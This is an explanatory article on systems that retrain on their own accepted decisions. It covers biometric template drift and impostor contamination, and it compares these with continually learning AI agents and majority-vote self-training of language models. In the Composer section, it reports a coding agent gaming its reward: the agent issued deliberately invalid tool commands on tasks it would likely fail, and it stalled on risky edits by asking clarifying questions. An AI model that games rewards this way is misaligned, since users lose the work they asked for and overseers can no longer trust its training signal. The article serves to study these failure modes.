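# AI systems that retrain on their own decisions: risks and safeguards learned from self-updating biometrics

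## How a system learns from decisions it has already accepted

A self-updating system changes its stored data using inputs it has already accepted. The best-studied examples come from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by a trait such as a face, a fingerprint or a typing rhythm. A phone that compares its owner's face with a stored record can also update that record when it lets the owner in, to keep up with a new beard or with age. Researchers have studied such systems for about twenty years and have measured how they go wrong. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision, now contain a similar feedback loop, and some commercial ones already learn from the work they do for customers. The biometric research is older and has better measurements than anything available on agents, so it is worth asking how much of it applies to them.

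### Verification and its two errors

Biometric verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. It begins with enrolment, when the person gives one or more samples, usually under supervision. The system turns each sample into a list of numbers and stores a record called the template. A template made up of several samples is called a gallery.

Later, somebody claims that identity and presents a new sample. The system compares the sample with the template and computes a matching score, which is higher the more similar the two are. If the score reaches the acceptance threshold, the system accepts the person. Some systems compute a distance instead and accept the person if it is no higher than the threshold.

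Such a system has two error rates: the false acceptance rate, which is the share of other people's attempts that it accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of the owner's attempts that it refuses. If 1,000 strangers each try once and three get in, the false acceptance rate is 0.3%. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away the owner more often, so judging the system requires both rates.

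Many papers combine the false acceptance and false rejection rates into one figure, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. This figure is a poor guide for a system that updates itself. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, found that updating methods that lower false rejections over time tend to raise false acceptances, and a single number hides this tradeoff. The threshold that yields the equal error rate may also be incompatible with the one that determines which samples the system learns from. The apparent trend depends on how the rate is calculated. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update*, calculated the equal error rate in three ways from one set of scores from a typing-rhythm system. Performance fell quickly when they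 calculated the rate separately for each session, but declined only mildly when they averaged each session with all the earlier ones. A single pooled figure showed no trend because pooling discards the order of events.

### The self-update procedure

Stored biometrics go out of date. *Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a survey of the field, attributes the loss of accuracy to ageing and to changing conditions of capture. An operator could enrol everyone again at intervals, but that costs time and staff, and people find it tiresome. Self-update avoids the cost by changing the stored record with samples that the system itself accepted, with no outside check of who gave them. Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, set out the traditional version as an algorithm. In words, and with the ordinary accept-or-refuse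 decision included, it runs as follows:

1. Enrol the person under supervision and store the samples. These are the only labels that anyone outside the system checks.
2. Compute an update threshold from the stored samples. This is the lowest matching score at which the system also learns from a sample, and designers often set it higher than the acceptance threshold.
3. Compare each new sample with the template, and accept or refuse the claimant.
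4. If the score also reaches the update threshold, give the sample the label of the stored sample nearest to it. This is a pseudo-label: a label that a system gives to its own data and then trains on as if it were known to be right.
5. Put the sample into the gallery and recompute the template.
6. Recompute the update threshold from the changed gallery and return to step 3.

In many designs, the system collects samples in a buffer and runs steps 4 to 6 offline in batches. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) tests the procedure alongside face recognition by deep neural networks, so it is not limited to older matching methods.

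The simplest template is the average of the gallery, and step 5 then comes down to one line of arithmetic. Let c be the old centre, x the newly accepted sample and n the number of samples in the average. The new centre is

c' = c + (x − c)/n

so the centre moves towards the new sample by one n-th of the distance between them. Suppose ten enrolled samples have their centre at (0, 0) and the system accepts a sample at (1, 0). With n = 10, the centre moves to (0.1, 0).

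That exact figure assumes that n stays at ten because the new sample replaces an old one at the centre. If the system keeps all eleven samples, n becomes 11 and the centre moves to about (0.091, 0). The difference matters little after one step, but it grows. Once a gallery that keeps every sample holds 1,000 samples, another one at distance 1 shifts the centre by only 0.001. The template has nearly stopped moving, which protects it against errors but also prevents it from following real changes in the face. The centre of a ten-sample window moves by about a tenth of the distance to the new sample at every update, however long the system has been running. If the window always drops the oldest sample, no enrolment samples remain after ten updates, and the whole template rests on pseudo-labels. How far an attacker can push a template depends heavily on which of the two designs the system uses.

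Giot and colleagues compared the fixed window and the growing gallery on typing rhythm, using 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. Impostors made 30% of the attempts. The team counted how many impostor samples each system learned from and how many of the owner's samples it failed to learn from. Of nine methods, the fixed window ranked second at keeping out impostors' samples, behind only the system that never updated, but eighth at learning from the owner's. The growing gallery ranked seventh at keeping out impostors' samples and third at learning from the owner's. The team got its best overall rankings by running the two designs side by side and combining their scores.

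One method from Orrù and colleagues limits the gallery to a fixed number of samples. Instead of dropping the oldest, it keeps those closest to the centre of the person's cluster, because unusual images are expected to overlap most with other people's faces. The researchers also argue that a small gallery leaves less room for an impostor. They knew of no real face verification product that had adopted self-update, which they attributed to concerns about storage and impostors, but Apple's Face ID was by then already updating its stored face data in use.

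### When acceptance serves as the label

The weak point of the procedure is step 4. The system cannot independently verify who gave the sample. It has only a score, which depends on the template that the sample is about to change. Acceptance both grants access and supplies the training label, so a wrong acceptance becomes a wrong training example. If a fixed system wrongly admits a stranger, the stranger's chances of being admitted again stay the same. In a self-updating system they rise, because the template has moved towards the stranger's sample.

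Using the numbers above, suppose the system accepts, and learns from, every sample within distance 1 of the centre. At first it rejects a stranger's sample at (1.05, 0). The same stranger then presents the sample at (1, 0), which passes and moves the centre to (0.1, 0). The rejected sample is now 0.95 from the centre, so the system accepts it. But a sample from the owner at (−0.95, 0), which would have passed before the update, is now 1.05 from the centre and fails.

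A strict update threshold makes such an accident rarer but does not rule it out. Drawing on earlier experiments, Orrù and colleagues describe galleries that start with neutral expressions in controlled light and at first add similar pictures of the same person. As the expressions and lighting get further from the original ones, the galleries gradually drift towards other users. Orrù and colleagues warn that this can happen even with the stricter threshold.

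A strict threshold also has a drawback, because the samples that least resemble the template can add the most to it. If the threshold were high enough to keep every impostor out, the system would mostly learn what it already has on file. Giot and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the template doesn't keep up as the person changes, and the gap between them widens just as it would if impostors had got in.

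Only a check from outside the system can guarantee that no impostor data enters the template. Giot and colleagues call updating with this guarantee supervised. Self-update is a form of semi-supervised updating, which lacks the guarantee, and the resulting harm depends on circumstances the designer does not control. They point to the share of attempts that come from impostors and the order in which samples arrive. If the owner's samples come first, they expect the template to fit the owner well before any impostor appears. If the impostors' samples come first, they expect the template to have absorbed several of them before the owner's first visit. A designer who tests only the first order will think the system is safer than it is.

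### The same loop in agents

A continually learning agent is an AI system that acts on tasks and changes its weights, memory, tools or procedures from what happens in use. (Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.) *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes every variety with one formula:

(θ', s') = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the agent retains outside them, e is the experience available for learning, and U is the rule that computes new weights and a new retained state from these three. The averaging rule for templates is a very simple case with no weights to change. In that case, s is the centre, e is the accepted sample, and U moves the centre 1/n of the way toward the sample.

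| Part of the loop | Self-updating biometrics | Continually learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Template or gallery | Weights, memory files, tools, written procedures |
| New material | A sample presented at the sensor | The record of a task: requests, actions, results |
| Source of the label | A score above the update threshold | The model's confidence, another model's verdict, a user's approval, or a checked outcome |
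| Update | The sample joins the gallery | Training adjusts the weights, or the agent rewrites a file |
| Effect of a wrong acceptance | A stranger's sample shapes the template | A bad action becomes an example or a lesson |

How easily a person can inspect or remove what a system has learned depends on where the system stores it. A memory is usually a piece of text. A procedure may be a set of instructions that the agent revised after a failure, and a tool may be a script that it wrote for one job and kept for the next. All of these resemble a gallery because a person can find the bad item and delete it. A training step, however, spreads its effect over a great many weights, so there is no separate item to delete.

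The source of the label matters at least as much. An agent that learns from the answers it is most confident about is the direct counterpart of biometric self-update, since the same model labels the answers and learns from them. Using a second model to label the answers is closer to what biometric researchers call co-update, in which a system uses two traits, such as face and fingerprint, and updates one based on the result from the other. A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. A user's approval comes from outside the system, but the user may not have checked the work. A checked outcome, such as a program passing its tests, is closest to supervised updating, provided that the tests cover what people want from the program.

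#### Coding assistants that train on their users' reactions

The clearest commercial cases are in programming. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept. A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a model and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher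 than before.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the loop that uses acceptance as the label. Pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance and ten seconds without pressing it counts as rejection, but neither signal shows whether the code works.

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, in a project that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the new version. In the company's own comparisons on live users, the gains were modest. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code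 rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

The same engineers report two cases in which the reward encouraged the wrong behavior. At first they discarded every example in which the agent, Composer, issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but the company found the second case through its own monitoring. Left uncorrected, that behavior would have sharply reduced how often the agent made edits.

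GitHub's Copilot assistant competes with Cursor. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also used data from individual subscribers, including outputs they accepted or modified, to train its models unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts enterprise customers. GitHub has not committed to a retraining schedule in these announcements, so its loop may be much slower than Cursor's.

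#### Agents that rewrite their memory

Other products learn without changing the model's weights. Claude Managed Agents, a service from the AI company Anthropic, lets customers run agents built on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the agents save what they learn as files, and several agents can share one store. In May 2026, Anthropic added a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and reorganises the memory accordingly (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The customer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

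The review setting determines whether the agent has an outside check on what it learns. If review is on and the reviewer reads carefully, the process is close to supervised updating. Without review, the agent's own interpretation of its past sessions goes straight into the files that guide its next ones. When agents share a store, a mistaken lesson from one can reach all the agents that read it, whereas in biometrics an error in one person's template ordinarily affects only that person.

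#### CLaaS

*CLaaS*, short for continual learning as a service (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), describes a research prototype that updates an agent's weights while it works. The system stores the record of each task in a buffer, along with a reward. A training process running in parallel draws batches from the buffer, adjusts a small set of added weights, and loads them into the live model. When the buffer is full, it drops its oldest records first, much like a fixed window in a biometric gallery.

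When a sample leaves a biometric window, the system recomputes the template without it, which removes the sample's direct influence. Removing a record from the CLaaS buffer only prevents further training on it, and the changes it has already made to the weights remain.

The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated instructions while a second, adaptive model tried to talk it out of them. Before any learning, the attacks cut its compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. After 100 scenarios, the best of three training methods had raised compliance to 75.2%. Giving the agent past examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, left compliance at 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning. With the best method, the agent also forgot less of what it had learned earlier, losing 4.2 percentage points compared with 8.9 for the prompt-based version. With one of the other methods,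 keeping records available for longer improved performance up to 25 updates but made it unstable at 50.

These results are good evidence that an agent can learn quickly from live use when its labels are correct. The benchmark's own verifier supplied the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when some labels are wrong. Fallah and colleagues eventually want to take the reward entirely from signals in the environment and from language models acting as judges. That would make the system usable in more places, but also more like biometric self-update.

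Learning without updating a model's weights is still unreliable even under good conditions. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional tasks while keeping their weights frozen. Each task has five levels, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving agents detailed feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

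### Model collapse is a separate problem

Model collapse can occur when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, much of it gathered from the web. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation learns mainly from the output of the one before, rare material disappears first and later models get steadily worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the decline stays within bounds if developers add synthetic text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. The severe result therefore depends on particular conditions and is not a general forecast for models trained on the web. Model collapse also lacks the most important feature of self-update, which is that a deployed system must accept an item before learning from it. Repeated sampling alone can cause the damage in model collapse, even if every sentence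 in the data is true. In a self-updating system, the harm comes through the system's decisions about what to accept, and each update changes how it makes the next one.

Drift is a gradual shift in what a system has stored or learned, whether it follows a real change or an error. Error reinforcement occurs when one wrongly accepted item makes further wrong acceptances more likely. Deliberate steering, known in security research as poisoning, means supplying data for a system to learn from with the aim of changing its later decisions.

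## How biometric templates drift and accepted errors build up

A template should drift when its owner grows a beard or gets older. But it can also drift because the system has learned from somebody else's samples, or from so many odd pictures of the owner that the template now overlaps with other people's records. The same calculation moves the template's centre in each case, so an engineer reading a log of the centre's position couldn't tell whether the owner's face had changed or a different face had taken its place.

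### An ageing owner and a slowly changing impostor

Suppose that over five years a phone accepts a hundred face samples and learns from every one. In the first case, all hundred came from the owner, and they changed because the owner aged. In the second case, the first thirty came from the owner, and then a sibling who looks much like the owner took over the phone. The sibling's face happened to change so that the remaining seventy samples were identical to those in the first case. This is unlikely but possible, because the system keeps only a list of numbers for each picture, and two faces can produce the same list.

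An update rule that uses only the accepted samples will produce the same template in both cases, because it receives the same hundred inputs in the same order. That template is right in the first case, but in the second it describes the wrong person, and the rule should have stopped learning after the thirtieth sample. Stopping there would protect the owner in the second case but lock the owner out in the first. A better formula cannot solve this, because the rule's inputs don't include the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

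The second case is rare, because most strangers look nothing like the owner and their faces do not change on demand. This is why self-update can work. The designer assumes that accepted samples come from the owner, and they usually do. But how often they do depends on who uses the device, which the designer cannot tell from the samples. The assumption is less reliable when twins or close relatives use the device, and even less so when somebody alters the samples on purpose.

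A designer might also limit how fast the template can change, because faces age slowly. This would prevent an abrupt switch to a stranger's face, but it would also stop the system from adapting when the owner shaves off a beard. It would not keep out the sibling, whose samples in this example shift the template only as fast as ageing would.

Only other information, such as a correctly typed passcode, can separate the two cases. Refused attempts may also help. If the owner still tries to use the phone in the second case, refusals will pile up while the sibling gets in, a pattern absent from the first case. But refused samples aren't labelled with names either, and an owner who has lost the phone produces no refusals.

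### Small steps and large jumps

Self-update also has the opposite weakness, which is that it tends to learn mainly what it already has on file. For example, an owner who returns from a long trip with a full beard may unlock the phone every day without ever reaching the update threshold. Rattani and Marcialis aimed to remove this weakness in *Biometric template update using the graph mincut algorithm*.

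It is therefore a little surprising that self-update with a strict threshold can ever follow a large change. Earlier experiments had shown the method working for several traits, but nobody had explained why, so Marcialis, Didaci and colleagues (2012) took up the question in *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?*. They considered the most cautious setting, the zeroFAR threshold, at which the false acceptance rate on the available data is zero. They gave a conceptual account of the mechanism and ran experiments on a public dataset built for studying adaptive systems.

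Didaci, Marcialis and Roli (2014), in *Analysis of unsupervised template update in biometric recognition systems*, explain the mechanism through path-based clustering. This method puts two points in the same group if a chain of short steps connects them, even if the points are far apart, whereas many other clustering methods group points that lie near a common centre.

Suppose a system compares each new sample with every stored one and adds it to the gallery if the nearest is within distance 0.5. The owner enrols at position 0, and over the years the owner's appearance moves to 2.0 in steps of 0.4. The system adds the sample at 0.4 because it is close enough to the enrolled one. The sample at 0.8 is too far from the enrolled one but only 0.4 from the newest, so the system adds it too. After five steps the gallery reaches 2.0, four times as far as the threshold would allow from the enrolled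 sample alone. If the owner's appearance had instead jumped from 0.4 to 1.2, the gap of 0.8 would have exceeded the threshold, and the system would have added nothing further in that direction until the owner presented a sample in between.

So, as Didaci and colleagues describe it, whether self-update can follow ageing depends on the path of the changes, not just on how much the person changes in total. The same mechanism explains drift into error. The rule requires every link in the chain to be short, but it cannot require all the links to belong to one person. If one of the owner's badly lit pictures lies within 0.5 of a stranger's picture, the chain can continue into the stranger's samples without a large step.

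Faces do not always change gradually enough for this method. Orrù (2021), in *Template update algorithms and their application to face recognition systems*, plotted how far later pictures of three people lay from the first picture of each, and described the changes in appearance as "random and non-gradual". Glasses, haircuts and beards can change a face within a day, while ageing changes it slowly. A chain of small steps can follow ageing, but its success with sudden changes depends on whether the stored samples happen to include a similar appearance.

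Rattani and Marcialis proposed judging all the collected samples together. Their method builds a graph that links the enrolled and new samples, weighting each link by how similar the two samples are. It then divides the graph by a minimum cut, which severs the least total similarity. A picture that looks unlike the enrolled ones can still fall on the owner's side if it is strongly linked to them through other pictures. They reported better face verification than with the self-update methods of the time, and *Biometric system adaptation by self-update and graph-based techniques* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2013) found the same advantage on a larger dataset. *A dual-staged classification-selection approach for automated update of biometric templates* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2012) tested a two-stage version, which first labels the samples and then selects which ones to keep. It cut the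 error on fingerprints by 67% compared with no updating.

That is a large gain, but the graph method still infers identity from similarity. It uses the evidence in the samples better than checking each sample against a threshold does, but it would give the ageing owner and the sibling the same template.

### Whether updating helps

For years researchers claimed that self-update copes with medium-term changes, but they had not tested it over such a period. Rattani, Marcialis and Roli (2011) did this in *Temporal Analysis of Biometric Template Update Procedures in Uncontrolled Environment*, using DIEE, a University of Cagliari dataset that spans a year and a half. They fed the samples to the system in batches, in the order of collection, and compared self-update with a method that uses a second trait. For each method, they measured how much of people's real variation the galleries captured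 and how much accuracy improved. In a companion study of faces and fingerprints, *Self adaptive systems* (2011), the same team concluded that self-updating keeps the classifier robust over time.

The face part of DIEE has 59 people with 60 pictures each, taken over six sessions from the front and at a fixed distance, which makes it a fairly easy test. Eighteen months is also a short time for studying ageing. *Biometric template update under facial aging* notes that experiments had shown the value of updating for changes in expression, lighting and pose, but that ageing had received little attention.

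#### Which samples to keep

Orrù and colleagues tested their rule of keeping only a fixed number of samples near the centre of a person's cluster. They used DIEE and two harder collections: FRGC, with 187 people in varied light, and a set of 390 web pictures of 16 people. They split each collection into seven batches, using the first as the starting gallery, the next five for updates and the last for testing. They tried two versions of the rule and, as a check, a third method that kept the samples furthest from each other.

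The third method, which favours variety, let in many impostors, while the galleries of the other two, which favour samples near the middle, stayed almost free of them. This suggests that variety is not what a gallery mainly needs. On the web pictures, the other two were also the only updating methods whose equal error rate never rose above that of a system without updates. The samples that carry the most information about how a face is changing also seem to be the most likely to belong to someone else.

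The experiment shows less about change over time. Some of the collections had no dates, so the researchers divided all of them into batches at random, and later batches did not represent later periods. The results concern variation between pictures, whatever its cause.

#### Faces over many years

*Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* supplies the missing chronological order by using pictures from people who photographed themselves every day and posted the results on YouTube. The collection, APE, covers 46 people over periods from less than one year to twelve. The researchers used each person's first five pictures as the gallery and divided the rest into nine consecutive batches. After updating the system on one batch, they tested it on the next. They set the update threshold at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

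The test used two versions of FaceNet, a neural network that turns a face into a list of numbers, and BSIF, an older technique in which engineers chose the features by hand. The first column of the table gives the equal error rate of the original gallery on the first batch, and the other columns give averages over the later batches.

| Features | Original gallery, first batch | No updates | Traditional self-update | Keeping samples near the centre |
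|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 3.51% | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 17.99% | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| BSIF | 19.78% | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

Traditional self-update, which keeps every sample that reaches the threshold, did slightly worse than no updating with all three kinds of features. The differences are smaller than the variation between batches, so the safest conclusion is that it didn't help. The researchers think impostors in the galleries probably caused this, and the share of impostors' samples did grow over successive batches. Keeping only the samples near the centre cut the error by 76% with the better FaceNet version, and by 43% and 57% with the other two kinds of features. Both methods started with samples that had passed an update threshold, but they differed in which of those samples they kept.

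Part of the improvement may have come from having more varied pictures in the gallery, rather than from following people as they aged. The five old pictures were consecutive entries in a daily series, so they probably looked much alike, and any gallery with a better spread of ordinary pictures might have done better. Even without updates, the average error was lower on the later batches than on the first, which is hard to reconcile with the five pictures simply getting less useful over time.

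The comparison with human supervision is weaker still. The experiments used random selection as a stand-in for an operator whose choices are unpredictable, and selecting samples near the centre worked better. But the random method drew from samples that the system had already labelled. A real operator could notice that a picture showed a stranger and delete it, so the result is weak evidence on whether people should check updates.

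Orrù's thesis enlarged APE to 98 people and measured how long an unchanged gallery stays accurate. With five stored pictures per person and no updates, the system recognised 92.1% of pictures for people whose series covered less than two years, 93.6% for those with two to five years, and 82.3% for those with more than five. The longest unbroken run of correct recognitions also fell, from 48% of a person's pictures in the group with the shortest series to 29% in the group with the longest. Each group contains different people, so time may not explain the whole difference. Still, a modern face matcher can apparently work for about five years with little updating. Selection near the centre lowered the equal error rate in all three groups, including those where the unchanged gallery already worked well.

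Together, these results support updating templates when the system chooses carefully what to keep. They give little support to the simplest form of self-update, at least for faces over long periods. The early DIEE results are more favourable to that simplest form, but they cover a shorter period and more uniform pictures.

### How errors build up without an attacker

Marcialis, Rattani and Roli (2008) conclude in *Biometric Template Update* that raising the update threshold does not keep all impostors out of the galleries, because update errors occur at any threshold. Their study, which used a face verification system, is by their account the first to test experimentally how these errors affect accuracy. They also warn that impostors in a gallery can degrade performance quickly.

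A zeroFAR threshold accepts no impostors in the comparisons used to set it, but it may still accept some later. If none of 3,000 independent impostor attempts passes, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts.) At that rate, 10,000 further attempts would add about ten impostor samples to the galleries. The estimate also covers only the original templates, which change as the system updates them.

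#### A model of one error leading to others

A small model helps show how much harm one wrong sample does, a question none of these studies addresses in quite these terms. The numbers in the model are invented for illustration.

Let R be the average number of further wrong samples that each wrong sample causes the system to learn from. One accidental error, the seed, leads on average to R more. Those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the seed, is

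1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. With R = 0.5 the total is 2, so every accident costs twice what it first appears to. With R = 0.9 it is 10. Once R reaches 1, each generation of errors is on average at least as large as the one before, the sum has no limit, and nothing in the model stops the growth.

R is roughly the number of impostor attempts made while a wrong sample is in the gallery, multiplied by how much that sample raises each attempt's chance of being added to the gallery. If a wrong sample stays for 20 impostor attempts and raises each one's chance by 2.5 percentage points, R is 0.5. A fixed window limits the number of attempts because it drops old samples, and a growing gallery reduces the added chance because each sample counts for less.

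An ordinary accuracy test uses a template that does not change, so it counts only the seeds. In the model, if seeds keep arriving at a steady rate in use, the long-run rate of wrong updates is 1/(1 − R) times the seed rate. Two systems with the same false acceptance rate in the laboratory could therefore differ fivefold in their long-run rate of wrong updates, if R is 0 for one and 0.8 for the other.

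Treating R as constant is a simplification. As a template moves away from its owner, R may rise because strangers match it more easily, or fall because few people's samples lie in that part of the space. A real gallery also can't contain more wrong samples than there are slots or attempts, so in practice "unchecked growth" means that other people's samples take over the template.

#### Impostors who make no special effort

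On this account, the share of attempts that come from impostors should matter a great deal. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013), in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, varied that share from 30% to 80% in a test with typing rhythm. The impostors were other participants who typed the same password without trying to imitate the owner. Specialists call this a zero-effort attack, even when nobody intends harm.

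The main dataset contains eight sessions of 50 samples from each of 51 people. Giot and colleagues used the first session for enrolment. In earlier experiments, the total number of attempts per session was fixed, so an 80% share of impostors would have left the owner only ten attempts, and a template could have failed simply because it had too few genuine samples. Giot and colleagues instead kept all 50 of the owner's samples, in their original order, and added about 21 impostor samples per session for a 30% share, 50 for an even split and 200 for an 80% share. They repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the results.

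The system used a fixed window and a growing gallery side by side, the combination that had ranked best in their 2012 comparison. They tried two update thresholds. The permissive one gave the equal error rate on the enrolment samples, and the strict one allowed 1% false acceptances on the same samples.

With the permissive threshold, the outcome depended on the share of impostors. When that share was 50% or less, the system learned from fewer than 10% of the impostors' samples, and this proportion fell from session to session. When the share was above 60%, the proportion rose from session to session. The owners and their samples were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the added impostors and what the system learned from them. Templates that had absorbed more impostor samples accepted further ones more readily, which is about as direct as evidence of error reinforcement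 gets in the biometric literature when no attacker is involved.

At an even split, fewer than five of the impostors' 50 samples entered the gallery in each session. The system missed at most 26% of the owner's 50 samples, so it learned from at least 37 of them, and impostors supplied less than an eighth of the new material. At an 80% share, there are 200 impostors' samples. Learning from 10% of them would add 20 to the gallery, up to about a third of the new material. In the model, four times as many impostor attempts would raise an R of 0.25 to 1, other things being equal. Giot and colleagues did not estimate R, but a switch from falling to rising error as the impostors' share increases is what one would expect if R crossed some such point.

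With the strict threshold, the system learned from roughly one in a thousand of the impostors' samples, whatever their share of the attempts, and the rate fell over time. But it also failed to learn from more than 84% of the owner's samples, and that share grew with each session. Its equal error rate was only slightly lower than with no updating. The permissive threshold gave far better accuracy as long as impostors made no more than half of the attempts.

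The better threshold depends on how common impostors are, which the system cannot observe. A designer who knew that they were rare would choose the permissive threshold. The threshold also does not transfer well from one group of people to another. On a second dataset, with 100 people typing a different phrase, the same permissive rule let in only about 3% of impostors' samples on average, compared with 11% on the first dataset, but it missed 32% of the owners' samples, compared with 16%.

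Even with 80% impostors and the permissive threshold, the updating system had a lower equal error rate than a system without updates. Its error rate rose from session to session, but the benefit of following the owner's changing rhythm still outweighed the damage. An operator who compared the two error rates would have seen that the updating system was more accurate, but not that a growing proportion of the samples it learned from came from impostors.

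These shares are high for a personal phone but more plausible for a shared computer or a login page that strangers can reach. Typing rhythm is also a noisy trait. Equal error rates on the main dataset averaged about 18%, so strangers get through far more often than with a good face matcher. The turning point somewhere between 50% and 60% is specific to this method and dataset, and it could be different for another trait.

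### Why some people's templates attract more errors

The averages also hide large differences between people. In 1998 George Doddington and colleagues, studying speaker recognition, sorted people into four types named after animals, a scheme now called Doddington's zoo. Sheep are the ordinary majority, whom a system recognises easily. Goats are people whose own samples often fail to match their templates. Lambs are easily confused with other people, so impostors get into their accounts more often than usual. Wolves are likely to be accepted as someone else, often without intending it, because their samples match other people's templates unusually well.

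Each group causes a different problem for self-update. Goats' samples seldom reach a strict update threshold, so their templates go out of date, even though goats most need theirs to adapt. A lamb's gallery receives more seeds, and because many strangers already score close to the threshold, a small change in the template can bring several of them over it. Lambs should therefore have a higher R than sheep. A single wolf can place seeds in many galleries.

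In 2009 researchers tested whether updating affects the four classes of users differently. They sorted the users of a face verification system into these classes, ran self-update on pictures from the Equinox database, and compared the effects on each class. They found strong evidence that the effects differed and suggested that systems should adapt their update procedures to each user.

An average R can look safe even when some people's values are not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 people in a hundred have an R of 0.2 and the other five have an R of 1.1. The average is about 0.25, which suggests that each accident eventually leads, on average, to about a third of a further error. That is roughly true for the 95. For the other five, an accident can start growth that ends with strangers dominating the template. A single error rate for all hundred people would barely reflect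 this growth, and the five would have little reason to suspect a problem until the system began to refuse them.

*Analysis of Doddington Zoo Classification for User Dependent Template Update* follows the 2009 suggestion and proposes updating typing-rhythm templates differently for each user group. The approach makes sense, but it needs a reliable way to assign the groups. Identifying the lambs requires knowing which accepted samples came from strangers, and a system in use lacks that information. The designer can sort people with labelled samples at enrolment, but the templates change afterwards. A sheep whose gallery has taken in a few strangers' samples may start to attract errors as a lamb does, while the system still treats that person as a sheep.

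## Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model can learn without an answer key by a method much like biometric self-update. It answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains on it. Most tests of the method use math problems, where a program can easily compare final answers. Researchers can also check the real answer key afterwards to see what the model learned.

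### Training without an answer key

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known solution with a vote, and so did *TTRL* (2025), whose name is short for test-time reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

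1. Draw a batch of questions and sample many answers to each from the current model. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
2. Group the answers by their final result, ignoring the reasoning, and take the commonest result as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the weights to favour the rewarded answers, and return to step 1 with the changed model.

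*TTRL* samples 64 answers for the vote and trains on 32 of them, while Shafayat and colleagues used 32 for both. Plain voting has no update threshold, so the model learns from a question even if the winning answer has only five votes out of 32.

Suppose the right result is 15, but only 14 of the 32 answers reach it and the other 18 agree on 12. The training rule that Shafayat and colleagues used gives each answer a number called its advantage:

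advantage = its own reward − the average reward of the other 31 answers

Each of the 18 wrong answers gets an advantage of 1 − 17/31, or about +0.45, and because this is positive, the update makes those answers more likely in future. Each of the 14 right answers gets 0 − 18/31, or about −0.58, and this negative advantage makes them less likely. Scoring this question with a real answer key instead of the majority vote would give advantages of the same size with opposite signs.

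Such a close vote could easily have gone the other way. If the model gives the wrong result with probability 18/32, the right result would win a majority in a fresh sample of 32 answers about 19% of the time. Once the probability of the wrong result reaches 70%, that chance falls to about 0.5%. When all 32 answers agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects training, whether the shared result is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote, and uses an outside tool to check answers and correct the vote.

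### The gap between producing and checking an answer

A model can learn from voting on its own answers only if the vote is right more often than a single answer. Shafayat and colleagues build on the idea of a generation-verification gap. Generation accuracy is the probability that one sampled answer is right. Verification accuracy is the probability that the answer a checker picks from several samples is right. The gap is positive when verification accuracy is higher.

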